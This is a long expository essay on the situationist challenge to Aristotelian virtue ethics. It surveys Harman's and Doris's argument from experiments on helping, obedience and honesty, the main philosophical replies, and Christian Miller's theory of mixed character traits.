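Gilbert Harman and John Doris used the experiments on helping and obedience to argue that Aristotelian virtue ethics is mistaken about people. Doris published his version in 1998 and expanded it in *Lack of Character*, and Harman published his first paper on the subject in 1999. Most philosophers who replied were critical, and many denied that the experiments showed what Harman and Doris thought.

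### Two stages

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy divides the argument into two stages. The first is about people:

1. If most people had global traits such as compassion, careful observation would find most of them acting compassionately in many different situations that call for it.
2. Careful observation does not find this.
3. Therefore, most people do not have global traits such as compassion.

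The second is about ethics:

4. Aristotelian virtue ethics assumes that people have such traits, and that the traits help to explain what they do.
5. Therefore, Aristotelian virtue ethics rests on a mistaken psychology.

Harman and Doris concentrated on compassion because psychologists had studied helping much more than other moral behaviour, but they expected research on the other virtues to produce similar results. In *As a Matter of Fact*, Doris and Stich (2005) argue that virtue ethicists make psychological assumptions, citing Aristotle's view that virtuous action comes from a "firm and unchangeable" character and that a good person will never do hateful things. Some virtue ethicists reply that virtue was always rare, which does not challenge the first stage of the argument, while others dispute that stage itself.

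The argument relies on what people's helping seemed to depend on, since bad behaviour alone would not be enough to support it. Most callers who found a dime helped, as did most people who were alone when they heard the scream. But if a caller helps only after finding a coin, the other person's need does not determine whether they help, and a compassionate person responds to need. Milgram's volunteers seemed to have the opposite fault, because they often continued despite screams that should have stopped them. The same reasoning counts against attributing vices to people, since a truly callous caller would not start helping strangers after finding a dime.

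### What Harman and Doris do not claim

Nobody in the debate denies that people have different dispositions. Critics have nonetheless often accused Harman and Doris of saying that character traits do not exist. Harman invited this by writing that there may be "no such thing as character" and by calling a paper "The Nonexistence of Character Traits", but Doris and Stich point out that he usually meant traits as people ordinarily conceive of them.

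Both philosophers think the evidence gives us good reason to believe that most people are not virtuous, which is a stronger claim than saying that nobody has proved most people virtuous. Neither claims that nobody is virtuous, and Doris accepts that the experiments leave room for a few virtuous people and a few vicious ones.

Harman also tried to explain why character seems so obvious by appealing to the fundamental attribution error, the tendency to explain an action by the person's character while overlooking the situation. Doris describes a survey in which Milgram asked people how far they would go if they were volunteers in his experiment. On average they expected to stop at around 150 volts, and none expected to go beyond 300. They thought at most 1 or 2% of other people would continue to 450 volts, but 65% of the volunteers in his fifth experiment did. Doubts about whether the shocks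 were real may explain part of the gap, but probably not most of it.

Clarke, in *The fundamental attribution error and Harman's case against character traits*, replies that there are good reasons to doubt that the error is as common in everyday life as in the laboratory. Even if it is common, people could overestimate the influence of character and still be right that character exists.

Harman (2009) later made a weaker claim in *Skepticism about Character Traits*. He writes that social psychology does not demonstrate that there are no character traits, but that it should make people less confident that there obviously are. He compares people who believe in character because of their own experience to psychotherapists who believe in their methods for the same reason. The comparison is fair up to a point, because a person who sees a colleague only at work has not seen how the colleague behaves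 elsewhere.

### Local traits

Doris thinks people have many local traits, which do not add up to anything as broad as compassion. One of his examples is "dime-finding, dropped-paper compassionate". Someone with this trait would reliably help pick up a stranger's dropped papers after finding a coin, but might just as reliably walk past them after finding none. A good enough list of a person's local traits would predict her behaviour well, but would not justify calling her honest or dishonest overall.

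Doris also thinks that a single person's local traits can differ greatly in moral quality. One of his examples is Wirths, a Nazi doctor who secretly treated Jewish patients after it became illegal and later committed war crimes at Auschwitz. Most people behave more consistently than this, but Doris suggests that much of their consistency comes from their circumstances. A person who meets the same few kinds of situation every week can look consistent without having any global traits.

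This view has practical consequences. Suppose a colleague you have been flirting with invites you to dinner while your spouse is away. If you trust your character, you might go, confident that you will stay faithful. Doris recommends declining over the phone, because it is easier to act on your values then than after some wine. His advice is sensible, but people who believe in virtue can take it too, since knowing one's weaknesses is part of practical wisdom.

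In *Virtue Ethics and Moral Psychology*, Upton (2009) summarises her objection that Doris's local traits do not deserve to count as character traits. They may also be empty labels. Calling a woman who helps after finding a coin "dime-finding compassionate" only redescribes what she did, unless the label also predicts what she will do the next time she finds one. The telephone experiment could not test this because it observed each caller only once. The better evidence for local traits comes from studies that observed the same people repeatedly, such as the one in which children who had copied from an answer key tended to do so again.

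### Whether the experiments test compassion

Gopal Sreenivasan's *Errors about errors* (2002) accepts the experimental results for the sake of argument but disputes what they measure. Sreenivasan's main example, as Upton explains, is Hartshorne and May's research on honesty. A child who pocketed loose change may not have thought of it as stealing. Even if it was stealing, it was a marginal case of dishonesty, and is weaker evidence about the child than a more serious theft would be. A child who lied about whether others had taken money may have been protecting them.

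Picking up dropped papers is also a marginal test of compassion. A man might leave a stranger to gather her papers and still spend months nursing a sick neighbour. Helping the man groaning in the doorway in the seminary experiment is a much better test, although the Stanford Encyclopedia lists Julia Annas and Robert Adams among the philosophers who doubt that even this experiment reveals much about compassion.

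Joel Kupperman and Christian Miller add that virtue does not require perfection. In *Indispensability of Character* (2001), Kupperman objects that Harman attacks too simple a view of character, and Miller points out that people can have a virtue to some degree and still fall short of it. They are right that one lapse proves little about a person, but Doris can agree, because he requires only that people with a trait act on it with a probability markedly above chance. The seminary result is hard to explain as isolated lapses. If each of the ten late students had a 60% chance of helping, the probability that at most one would help is about 1 in 600.

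That calculation assumes that the students recognised the man's need, and some of them apparently did not. Failing to notice is a better excuse than indifference, but it does not show that they were compassionate in the full Aristotelian sense, because part of having that virtue is noticing when compassion is needed.

### Competing duties

Other philosophers suggest that the participants had compassion but that another virtue or duty outweighed it. Milgram's volunteers may have given too much weight to obedience, and people who heard the scream may have trusted the judgement of the stranger sitting beside them.

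This works quite well for the hurried students, since the Kansas experiment suggests that a sense of obligation helped keep them walking. But it does not show that they weighed their obligations correctly. Stopping to ask a man if he was all right would have taken less than a minute, and the people waiting would probably have forgiven the delay.

Anyone who explains the results by a competing virtue, such as obedience, also has to explain why behaviour changed between versions of an experiment. If most of Milgram's volunteers obeyed because they were obedient by character, most should also have obeyed when the experimenter gave his orders by telephone. But most volunteers in that version stopped before the end. The experimenter had the same authority in both versions, but he was harder to defy when he was in the room.

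The effect of the found coin is even harder to explain by other duties. Some callers were no doubt hurrying to catch a bus or collect a child, but unless the experimenters chose who would find a dime, such callers should have been about equally common in both groups. Other duties might therefore explain why some people did not help, but not why helping was so much more common among people who had found a coin.

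### Embarrassment and confusion

Some situationists wrote as if "situational forces" could replace beliefs, desires and character in explaining what people do. But a situation can affect what someone does only by affecting what she notices, thinks, wants or fears. The psychologists John Sabini and Maury Silver objected to the situationist view in 2005, arguing that the people in the classic experiments were confused about what was happening and inhibited by fear of embarrassment, and that most of us do not realise how powerful a motive embarrassment is.

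They are probably right about this, but it does not show that people have the virtue Harman and Doris said was missing. Doris does not object to explaining behaviour by people's motives. And a compassionate person with ordinary courage would risk looking foolish to find out whether a woman was trapped under a bookcase. Sabini and Silver themselves accept that features of a situation with no moral significance of their own can influence behaviour. Their account makes the failure to help easier to understand and perhaps easier to prevent, since people who know that embarrassment is holding them back may be able to ignore it.

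This explanation fits the seminary experiment less well. Each student met the man alone, so there was no audience to cause embarrassment, although the student may have dreaded arriving late. The students may also have been unsure what was wrong with the man, but so were those with time to spare. Confusion could explain the difference in helping only in combination with hurry, which left less time to clear it up. In the telephone experiment, there was little to be confused about, and finding an empty coin slot was not embarrassing.

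### Acting for reasons

Rachana Kamtekar argued in 2004 that the experiments have little to do with character as virtue ethicists understand it, because virtue does not consist in behaving uniformly. Kamtekar thinks we have to consider people's own values, goals and plans to judge whether they are consistent, since behaviour that looks erratic to an observer may make sense to them. In Upton's account of the argument, nobody could help on every occasion, because anyone who tried would have to give up all their own projects and might even have to abandon one person in need whenever another came along.

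A hurried student could use this defence. He might say that he had made a promise, that the man did not seem to be in danger, and that someone with more time would soon come by. These are reasons, though whether they are good enough is a moral question. But the Stanford Encyclopedia notes that students who failed to notice the man's need cannot have weighed it against anything.

Some philosophers, most prominently John McDowell, understand virtue mainly as a way of seeing what matters in a situation. On this view, the experiments might show only that people's actions are unreliable, not that their moral vision is. Doris imagines an epitaph for someone virtuous in this sense: "his ethical perceptions were unfailingly admirable, although he behaved only averagely". He also argues that moral vision is itself unreliable, since hurry seems to have affected what some of the students saw. He cites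 research by the psychologist Stephen Ceci suggesting that reasoning skills often fail to transfer between closely related tasks. Someone good at mathematics in the classroom may be much worse at similar calculations at work, and the ability to notice moral problems could vary in the same way.

Measuring consistency against a person's own goals also risks making it too easy to achieve. A man who is generous only when his boss is watching is consistent relative to his plan to get promoted. Kamtekar can answer that virtue requires good values as well as a coherent outlook. But then a defender of the students has to show that their reasons were good, not just that they had reasons.

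The found coin is a much clearer problem for this reply, because it would be very odd to justify ignoring someone by saying that one had not found a dime. Harman tells Kamtekar that it does not matter whether psychologists and virtue ethicists define traits differently, so long as the results cast doubt on the traits that virtue ethicists believe in. If finding a coin really had the effect that Isen and Levin reported, the result would cast doubt on compassion under almost any definition. This case is the hardest for Kamtekar to explain, but it also has the weakest evidence, because the finding has replicated poorly.

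### Building global traits from patterns

Daniel Russell and Nancy Snow defend virtue by appealing to if-then signatures, which can cover settings that look very different. The Stanford Encyclopedia gives the example of a person afraid of rats. He will run from a rat in his bedroom, at the office or by the pool, because each encounter activates the same beliefs about disease and the same desire to avoid it. Another person's need could trigger compassion in a similar way across different settings.

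This shows how a global trait could exist, but it does not show that most people have one, and a person's pattern might be the wrong one. If the coin made callers more helpful by cheering them up, for example, their pattern would be something like "if I am in a good mood, I help". Miller, who later developed the theory that most people have mixed traits, has argued that people do have global helping traits related to mood. According to Upton, he does not think these traits amount to compassion, which should not depend on how cheerful someone feels.

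The hurried student's pattern might be "if someone needs me and nobody else is waiting, I help". Whether that is a virtue depends on how the student's response changes with the stakes. The pattern would be reasonable in someone who, when hurried, walks past a man with a cough but stops for a man who is bleeding. The seminary experiment did not vary how badly the man needed help, so it cannot show whether the students were like this.

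### The argument without the failed findings

Doris anticipated that some of the research might fail. In *Lack of Character*, he writes that his argument does not depend on "an experiment or two" and that critics would have to deal with a large body of work. This standard is reasonable, but it protects his argument less than it seemed to in 2002, because publication bias can make the results of many studies agree, as it probably did with the experiments on disgust.

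The replication failures have also been uneven. *A plague on both your houses* contrasts a person who gives in to temptation, whom virtue ethicists can easily understand, with a person who behaves badly after an unnoticed cue about physical coldness, whom their theories do not account for. Results of the second kind threaten virtue ethics more, and they have replicated poorly or not at all.

The remaining evidence does not directly show that any single irrelevant feature of a situation sways most people, which would take a gap of more than 50 percentage points between conditions. Finding a coin, being with a passive stranger and being in a hurry all produced gaps that large in the original reports. But the coin result has not held up, the average bystander effect is much smaller, and the size of the effect of hurry is very uncertain. Milgram's volunteers became far less obedient when two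 other people refused to continue, but the refusals also gave them a reason to reconsider.

Smaller effects could still support the conclusion that most people lack global traits, if different features sway different people. Suppose that each of ten irrelevant features changes the behaviour of 15% of people. If the same 15% are susceptible to all ten, the other 85% are not swayed by any of them. If susceptibility to each feature is independent of the others, only about 20% are not swayed by any. Experiments that vary one feature and observe each person once cannot distinguish these possibilities. Being swayed once or twice also would not prove that someone lacked compassion, since Doris does not require a trait to be perfectly reliable.

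Doris has since updated his position to account for the replication problems. Romero (2025), in *Character Trouble in Times of Metascientific Trouble*, describes the updated position as the view that traits have surprisingly limited influence on behaviour across diverse situations. Romero finds this view compelling but objects to Doris's use of conventional labels for effect sizes, because they obscure practical significance. For example, the average bystander effect falls between "small" and "medium" by the usual convention, but neither label helps anyone decide how much it matters if 15 people in every 100 stop helping when others are present.

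The better evidence for the first stage now comes from studies that follow the same people. The correlation of about .23 between Hartshorne and May's honesty tests does not depend on a surprising effect in a few dozen participants. It suggests that children have a weak general tendency towards honesty or dishonesty, much weaker than the dependable trait Aristotle described. A recent handbook chapter, *Moral Character* (2025), calls people's moral dispositions "fairly consistent" across situations and over time. That need not conflict with the older results, because a weak tendency can still produce stable averages, but virtue requires more than behaving well on average.

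The effects of order and wording on moral judgement have also held up well, and they weaken the appeal to reasons. Kamtekar's defence relies on people's ability to see which features of a situation matter. That ability is failing when professional philosophers, who have had unusual amounts of practice at moral reasoning, judge the same case differently because they read another case first. These judgements are about hypothetical trolley cases, so they do not show that the same philosophers would act inconsistently in real life. But they make it harder to assume that people are usually responding to good reasons when their conduct varies.

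The first stage of the argument therefore holds only in a weaker form. It is still reasonable to believe that most people lack dependable global virtues, but not that coins and smells determine what most people do. The weaker conclusion damages virtue ethics only if virtue ethicists were committed to thinking that most people are virtuous.

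## The reply that virtue was always rare

Many defenders of virtue ethics accept that most people lack the virtues. They argue that the theory never included the claim that virtue is common, so experiments in which most people behave badly do not refute it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes this "rarity reply" as perhaps the most widely used response to Harman and Doris.

The idea that virtue is rare goes back at least to Plato, so philosophers did not invent it to explain away Milgram's results. In the *Republic*, Glaucon describes a ring that makes its wearer invisible, and suggests that nobody who could get away with anything would stay virtuous. Near the end of the book, the souls of the dead choose their next lives, and a man who lived decently in a well-run city chooses to be a tyrant. Kupperman takes this to mean that the man was never truly virtuous, because he had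 behaved well out of habit in a place with few temptations. On this reading, Plato thought that very few people are virtuous and that most other people's conduct depends heavily on their circumstances, which is close to what situationists think.

Aristotle writes near the end of the *Nicomachean Ethics* that "the many naturally obey fear, not shame", and that they avoid wrongdoing because of the punishment. Translators disagree about how to describe these people. Several versions collected by WIST, a quotations website, have "the masses", which could mean a social class, while one has "most men", which clearly means the majority. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that Aristotle also says anyone not "maimed" in their capacity for virtue can acquire it through study and care. He seems to have thought that few people are virtuous but that many more could be. Much of the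 modern dispute is about whether virtue ethicists can still believe both.

In 1999 the philosopher Michael DePaul argued that the experimental results are "pretty much exactly" what Plato and other classical theorists would have predicted. This is fair for the obedience experiments, in which people gave in to pressure, but less convincing for the found-coin experiment. Alfano (2013) points out in *Identifying and Defending the Hard Core of Virtue Ethics* that situationists think conduct also depends on things that tempt nobody. Plato's invisible man does wrong because he has something to gain, whereas a caller who finds the coin slot empty gains nothing by ignoring a stranger. But the coin result has replicated poorly, so the remaining evidence fits Plato better than the original evidence did.

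### What one experiment cannot show

Athanassoulis (1999), in *A Response to Harman*, argues that virtue ethics needs virtue to be possible, not common. She also argues that experiments on behaviour reveal little about character, because people in very different states can act the same way. Aristotle distinguished four such states. A virtuous person does the right thing gladly, and a continent person does it after a struggle. An incontinent person does wrong after a struggle, and a vicious person does wrong without one.

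Alzola (2012), in *The Possibility of Virtue*, contrasts two of Milgram's volunteers who both continued to 450 volts. One, a businessman, arrived smiling and was soon stuttering and muttering "Oh God, let's stop it". The other, whom Milgram called Bruno Batta, seemed indifferent to the victim and blamed him for being stubborn. The businessman looks incontinent, in the sense of acting against his own better judgment, and Batta looks much worse, but a count of obedient volunteers does not distinguish between them.

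Good behaviour is just as ambiguous. To use one of Athanassoulis's examples, a seminary student who stopped for the man in the doorway might have hoped to appear in the student newspaper as a hero. So many of the people who help in an experiment may not be virtuous.

An experiment can also miss virtuous people. If one person in a hundred is virtuous, a study of 40 people has about a two-in-three chance of including none of them. A larger study would include some, but testing each person once could not identify them.

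Suppose psychologists devise ten different tests of compassion, and 40% of people pass each one. If passing one test makes a person no more likely to pass another, about one person in 10,000 (0.4¹⁰) will pass all ten. The pass rate for each test would also be 40% if 5% of people always passed and everyone else passed about 37% of the time, but then about one person in 20 would pass all ten.

Correlations would not make this reliable minority obvious either. Any two of the tests would correlate at only about .08, well below the average of about .23 in Hartshorne and May's research on children. To find the minority, psychologists would have to give all ten tests to the same people. Among 1,000 participants, they could expect about 50 to pass every test if the minority existed, and probably none if it did not. But they should not require a perfect score, because even someone with a 95% chance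 of passing each test has only a 60% chance of passing all ten.

The rarity reply therefore succeeds against anyone who concludes from a few experiments that nobody is virtuous. But Doris never drew that conclusion, and although the results cannot rule out a virtuous minority, they do not show that one exists.

### Looking for the few

Hartshorne and May tested the same children repeatedly. According to Alzola, 7% of them never cheated and fewer than 4% cheated at every opportunity. The 7% is stronger evidence of consistent honesty if each child had many opportunities to cheat. If every child had an independent 50% chance of cheating on each test, about 6% would stay honest through four tests, but only about 0.1% through ten. Children who never cheated may also have been honest only out of fear.

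Adults are harder to study. Alfano remarks that testing whether someone is a saint would mean "systematically tempting and tormenting the poor person", and ethics committees would object to that. Researchers can instead begin with people whose conduct already stands out. Jeremy Frimer and colleagues interviewed 25 winners of a national award for extraordinary volunteering and 25 ordinary people with similar backgrounds. Alfano reports that the award winners were more committed both to their own interests and to those of their communities, and had done more to bring the two together.

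This is useful evidence about how people sustain unusual generosity. People may volunteer for longer if they do not experience every good deed as a sacrifice. But the award recognised one kind of good conduct, and the study relied on interviews, so it cannot show whether the winners were also honest with their employers or brave in an emergency.

Kupperman repeats a story he heard from the anthropologist Richard Shweder. In the story, one student walked out at the start when researchers ran Milgram's experiment at Princeton, and he later exposed the My Lai massacre, in which American soldiers killed Vietnamese civilians. If the story is accurate, this man resisted authority in two very different situations, years apart. But people remember him because the two acts match, and nobody tells stories about the volunteers who defied Milgram and then did nothing remarkable.

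Heroic acts can also make a person seem more reliably courageous than he is. Alfano imagines a man, Romo, who risks his life to save someone from an oncoming train. Romo would also save people from a charging bull or a murderer with a knife, but only when he is in a good mood. A witness to the rescue would call him courageous, and further rescues might seem to confirm it. Only someone who also saw him in a bad mood would learn how unreliable he was.

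### Ideals and factual claims

A purely normative virtue ethics is only about how people ought to be, so evidence about how they behave cannot refute it. The possible exception is evidence that human beings cannot be virtuous, since it is hard to see how people could be obliged to become something they cannot be. The rarity reply, however, also includes a factual claim, that a few people are virtuous.

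Philosophers call a theory *empirically adequate* if the psychology it assumes fits what researchers observe of people. What this requires depends on how much the theory assumes:

| Claim | What would count against it |
|---|---|
| Virtue is a worthwhile ideal | Proof that humans cannot be virtuous |
| A few people are virtuous | Repeated tests of many people that find no consistently good minority |
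| Almost anyone could become virtuous | Good upbringing and practice that still leave most people unreliable |
| Aiming at virtue makes people behave better | Trials in which people who aim at it behave no better than others |

A virtue ethicist who falls back on virtue as a rare ideal avoids refutation by the experiments but gives up some of the theory's appeal. Virtue ethicists have often said that their psychology is more realistic than that of rival theories, which tell people to obey universal principles or bring about the best consequences. Alasdair MacIntyre wrote that much human behaviour would be "genuinely inexplicable" without the virtues. Alfano objects that if hardly anyone is virtuous, the virtues cannot explain much of what people do.

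An Aristotelian can answer that virtue ethics also explains behaviour that falls short of virtue. On this account, the businessman in Milgram's laboratory knew what was right but was too weak to do it. That is a good explanation, but Kantians and utilitarians can also say that people are weak, so it does not restore the advantage that virtue ethics was supposed to have over their theories.

Rarity is also a problem for anyone who thinks virtue should be open to all. Alfano considers the principle that almost anyone can be virtuous, and weakens it to say that almost anyone can reliably *act* as a virtuous person would. He thinks situationist findings threaten even this, because if situations have so much influence, perhaps no intervention could make most people reliable. But the findings also give some reason for hope, since most of Milgram's volunteers stopped when they saw others refuse.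 Alfano suggests using the influence of situations to help people imitate virtue.

### Whether an ideal can guide everyone else

By 2002 Doris was emphasising a more practical objection. If most people will never be virtuous, it is unclear what use virtue ethics is to them. Aristotle would have taken this seriously, because he said he was studying virtue to become good, not just to know what it is.

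The philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah, whom Alzola quotes, replies that acquiring virtue is difficult but not impossible, and that people may make progress by aspiring to the full ideal. This is plausible, since someone who tries to be perfectly patient and fails can still become more patient. Alzola is less confident, and worries that if people are very susceptible to their situations and unaware of it, normal people may be unable to develop the virtues at all.

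Even an attainable ideal can be a poor model to copy. A perfectly temperate man can keep whisky in the kitchen, but a man who is trying to stop drinking should not. He can still share the temperate man's aim, but he needs to ask how someone with his weaknesses could achieve it. A virtue ethicist can accept this by saying that people should do what a virtuous person would *advise* them to.

Alfano thinks that asking what a virtuous person would advise creates another problem. Virtue ethicists complain that other theories separate people's reasons from their motives. A woman who visits a sick friend should be thinking about her friend, not about whether her visit maximises happiness. But if she has to ask what a virtuous person would do, she is thinking about an imaginary stranger. One answer is that she may need to ask this only while she is learning, just as a beginner at the piano has to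 think about where to put each finger.

### Virtue as a skill

Aristotle himself compared virtues to skills. He thought people acquire virtues through practice and training, as they learn to build or play an instrument, and Russell (2023) stresses how ordinary he thought this process was. In 2014 Micah Lott combined this comparison with the reply that virtue is rare. If virtue is a difficult skill, we should expect few people to master it, just as few people who take piano lessons become concert pianists. But most people who practise improve, so the same account explains how people who never become virtuous might still become better.

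The Stanford Encyclopedia's entry on moral psychology, which Doris co-wrote, treats this approach as promising because psychologists know a good deal about how people acquire skills, but it also raises several doubts. High-level skill takes an enormous amount of practice, and people rarely excel in more than one area. Experts on baseball trivia remember facts about baseball unusually well, but they are no better than other people at remembering other things. In 1973 William Chase and Herbert Simon found that chess masters' superior memory for positions largely disappears when the pieces are arranged at random.

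This is awkward for virtue ethicists, because someone skilled at being honest in business might not be honest in marriage. If moral skills are as narrow as many other skills, they look like Doris's local traits. Defenders could reply that some abilities, such as noticing that another person is upset, are useful in many situations. They would then have to show that practising such an ability in one setting improves conduct in others.

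Feedback is also a difficulty. A chess player who makes a bad move often loses, and ratings based on wins and losses identify the best players. Morality has no agreed score, and people who disagree about what is right will also disagree about who the experts are. Someone who gives a grieving friend tactless advice may get polite thanks and never learn that it hurt. Studying ethics apparently does not provide the right practice, since ethics professors behave about as well as other professors.

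Talent may matter too. The encyclopedia points out that practice cannot turn a jockey into an American football lineman. If virtue requires an uncommon talent, it will remain rare however well people are taught, and Aristotle was too optimistic about how many could acquire it.

Virtue also differs from skill in that it requires the motivation to act well, not just the ability. A pianist who refuses to play is still a good pianist, but a man who prefers to lie is not honest just because he could tell the truth. Practice might make people able to act well without making them care enough to do so. Milgram's volunteers needed no special ability to stop pressing the switches, although some may have needed practice at defying someone in authority.

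These doubts are strongest where virtue is most demanding. People can reasonably disagree about how much to give to charity or when to tell a dying man the truth, which makes expertise hard to recognise. But almost everyone agrees that a person should stop giving shocks to a man who is screaming to be released. The encyclopedia argues that virtue ethicists owe an account of how ordinary people can reach at least this minimal decency. The skill view suggests that they can do so by practising the particular things they find hard, such as interrupting an experimenter or being the first in a room to stand up. Experiments would be needed to show whether people who had practised these things in a classroom would also do them in a real emergency.

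## The theory that most people have mixed traits

People can lack the virtues without being vicious or lacking character altogether. The philosopher Christian Miller thinks most people have *mixed traits*. These are global traits made of both good and bad dispositions, and they are not good enough to be virtues or bad enough to be vices. He set out this theory in *Moral Character: An Empirical Theory* (2013) and *Character and Moral Psychology* (2014).

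Miller agrees with Harman and Doris that few people are compassionate or honest, but he doesn't think people's traits are narrow. He thinks the same dispositions operate in settings that look very different, so a person's conduct can vary widely while the trait behind it stays the same. In *Categorizing Character* (2017), Miller also argues that philosophers should stop sorting people into Aristotle's virtuous, continent, incontinent and vicious types, because people are more complicated than that. For example, someone who can never refuse dessert may have no trouble paying taxes honestly.

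### What compassion and cruelty require

Miller thinks that virtues come in degrees but also have a threshold. One honest person can be more honest than another, but someone who falls far enough short is not honest at all. Miller proposes these minimum conditions for compassion, among others:

- A compassionate person typically tries to help when the need is obvious and helping takes very little effort.
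- Her helping does not depend on feelings such as moderate guilt or a good mood. She would help about as often in the same situations without them.
- It does not depend on the absence of things like moderate embarrassment or a bad mood either.
- She helps mainly for reasons that deserve moral praise, such as concern for the other person.

These conditions are deliberately modest. Aristotle's virtuous person has no desires that conflict with acting well, but Miller doubts that any human could meet that standard. In his view, a weakly virtuous person can occasionally give in to temptation, especially when acting well is very demanding.

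The theory needs similar conditions for vices. A cruel person would presumably hurt others when it was easy and safe, with little reluctance and without anyone insisting. Most of Milgram's volunteers do not fit that description, since they stopped before the end when the experimenter gave his orders by telephone. Miller contrasts compassion with the vice of apathy. An apathetic person would have no strong desire to help others for their own sake, but Miller thinks experiments on empathy show that most people have such desires.

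### Guilt, embarrassment and empathy

Miller calls the influences that make people more likely to help *enhancers*, and those that make them less likely to help *inhibitors*. Guilt is an enhancer. In an experiment published in 1972, Regan and colleagues led some participants to think they had broken a stranger's camera. A few minutes later, participants had a chance to tell a shopper that her bag was leaking candy. Of those who thought they had broken the camera, 55% told her, compared with 15% of the others.

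Miller's explanation is that a guilty person wants to feel less guilty, believes that helping the shopper would achieve this, and cannot think of a better way, so he comes to want to help her. The same person may avoid helping if he thinks it would prolong his guilt. Good moods work similarly, because people who want to stay cheerful may avoid helping when it would spoil their mood.

Fear of embarrassment inhibits helping. Miller, like Sabini and Silver, thinks it partly explains why so few people sitting with a passive stranger went to the screaming woman. Empathy enhances helping and has more moral merit than guilt. In 1982 Toi and Batson gave people a chance to help a classmate who had broken both legs in an accident. Of those encouraged to empathise with her, 71% agreed to help, compared with 33% of the others. Miller thinks the people encouraged to empathise agreed mainly for her sake.

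Suppose Tom wants to relieve any guilt he feels, hates looking foolish, and wants to ease other people's suffering when he imagines it vividly. On Monday he scratches a neighbour's car, and an hour later he runs after a stranger who has dropped a glove, because a good deed makes him feel less guilty. On Wednesday, in a waiting room, he hears a thud and a groan next door. Nobody else looks up, so he stays in his chair. On Friday he reads a message from an injured colleague, pictures her alone at home, and spends the evening cooking for her.

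Tom's character stays the same all week, though he might seem considerate on Monday, callous on Wednesday and compassionate on Friday. He would have let the stranger walk on if he had not scratched the car, and he would have gone to look if he had been alone in the waiting room. He does not meet Miller's conditions for compassion, because his helping depends too much on guilt and embarrassment. But he is not apathetic, since he cooked for his colleague out of concern for her. His trait is global because the same fear of looking foolish would hold him back on a train or at a party.

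### Cheating a little

Miller (2021), in *The Philosophy and Psychology of Character*, proposes that an honest person regularly refrains from cheating when she takes part freely and the rules are fair, even if cheating would certainly benefit her. He thinks most people fall short of this standard. They believe cheating is wrong, but they also want to cheat when the benefits clearly outweigh the drawbacks, and to keep thinking of themselves as honest.

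Someone with all these attitudes will often cheat by a small amount. He might exaggerate his charitable donations by $50 on his tax return but never claim thousands of dollars he did not give, because then he could no longer think of himself as honest.

Miller cites the experiment with the Ten Commandments. Students who had no chance to cheat solved an average of 3.1 puzzles out of 20. Those who could cheat and had recalled books claimed an average of 4.2, although they could have claimed all 20. Miller's account of cheating does not depend on the effect of recalling the Commandments, which failed to replicate.

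The average could have risen by 1.1 because most of these students cheated a little, or because about one in 15 claimed to have solved all 20 puzzles and the rest were honest. To tell whether modest cheating is common, researchers have to look at what each student claimed.

### Four pictures of ordinary character

Bates and Kleingeld (2018), in *Virtue, Vice, and Situationism*, suggest that many people have global vices that involve no malice, such as laziness, cowardice and selfishness. Selfishness can make behaviour look inconsistent. Kleingeld (2015), in *Consistent egoists and situation managers*, imagines a politician who helps people in need when cameras are present and ignores them otherwise. A situationist might say she has a local trait of helping in front of cameras. Kleingeld instead proposes that she is always selfish, and the cameras change what is in her interest.

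Researchers cannot distinguish these views with a single staged emergency. A man who stays in his chair when he hears a groan might be a coward, have a mixed trait, or have a local trait that makes him unhelpful in waiting rooms. He might also be a compassionate man who misjudged what he heard. Researchers would have to give the same people several private chances to help with little effort or risk, and encourage them to empathise on only some of those occasions. The table shows what each view predicts for most people.

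| Most people have | Without encouragement to empathise | With encouragement | In a different setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virtue | Usually help | Usually help | Usually help |
| Selfishness | Rarely help | Rarely help | Rarely help unless it benefits them |
| Mixed traits | Sometimes help | Help more often | Respond to empathy in a similar way |
| Local traits | Depends on the setting | Depends on the setting | Hard to predict from the first setting |

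A selfish person might help just to stop feeling upset about someone else's pain, so the experimenters should also give everyone an easy way to leave and forget about the person in pain. If people still help more after empathising, that favours mixed traits over selfishness. Toi and Batson's results are some evidence for this, but we can't tell from them whether the same people would respond to empathy in other situations.

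Either mixed or local traits could explain the weak correlations Hartshorne and May found between honesty tests. If one test tempts children with money and another with a chance to look clever, a child with a mixed trait might cheat on only one of them. Miller's theory also predicts that tests with the same temptation should correlate more strongly, even when their settings look different.

### Doubts about the evidence

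Some of Miller's evidence comes from research on mood and helping, where important results have failed to replicate. Westra's *In Defense of Ordinary Moral Character Judgment* argues that Miller's survey is broad enough for his overall argument to survive even if a significant proportion of the studies fail. That is plausible for the claim that people's helping varies, but less so for the claim that most people lack compassion. Some of Miller's conditions for compassion require that a person's helping not depend on their mood, and if moods have little effect, more people will meet those conditions.

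Miller could then rely on evidence that people don't help even when it is easy. For example, 85% of the people who had not been made to feel guilty said nothing about the leaking bag. But that example involves only one minor favour. In *Commentary On The Character Gap*, Nancy Snow challenges his theory with the 2017 meta-analysis of helping, in which people often helped even in discouraging conditions.

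It is also unclear whether guilt makes people help for selfish reasons. A review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews of Miller's 2013 book suggests that guilt may make people pay more attention to how they affect others. They might then notice the shopper's problem and help because they care about it.

Another worry is that a theory with dozens of dispositions can explain any result. It can explain why a guilty man helps by his wish to relieve his guilt, or why he doesn't by his belief that helping would prolong it. The Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews review of Miller's 2017 book, *The Character Gap*, raises the related problem that describing someone as helpful when unhurried, cheerful and near the smell of cinnamon buns may be accurate but doesn't help much to predict what he will do. The reviewer also complains that Miller slides between experimental results and the behaviour of an imaginary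 man called Frank.

A new version of the camera experiment could address the worries about guilt and flexibility. Suppose half of the people who thought they had broken the camera could pay for the repair before they met the shopper. If people help the shopper in order to relieve their own guilt, those who have already paid should help less often. If guilt instead makes people more attentive, and that attention lasts, paying should make less difference. Researchers can use Miller's theory to make risky predictions like this, but only if they decide in advance which desires a situation will activate.

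### Where to draw the line

Miller acknowledges that thresholds for traits are unpopular among personality psychologists, who usually measure traits by degree. If people rate their own generosity from 1 to 9, a psychologist has no obvious reason to say that generosity begins at 7. Miller answers that philosophers have to argue for the criteria, and psychologists can then find out how many people meet them.

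Miller is right that data alone cannot settle what counts as a virtue. A driver who stops at 60% of red lights is not a slightly safe driver. But the claim that most people lack compassion may depend on where the threshold is set. Suppose people's rates of helping in easy cases are spread evenly between 40% and 90%. If compassion requires helping at least 60% of the time, then 60% of people are compassionate, but if it requires 80%, only 20% are. Miller's word "typically" is too vague to determine which threshold applies.

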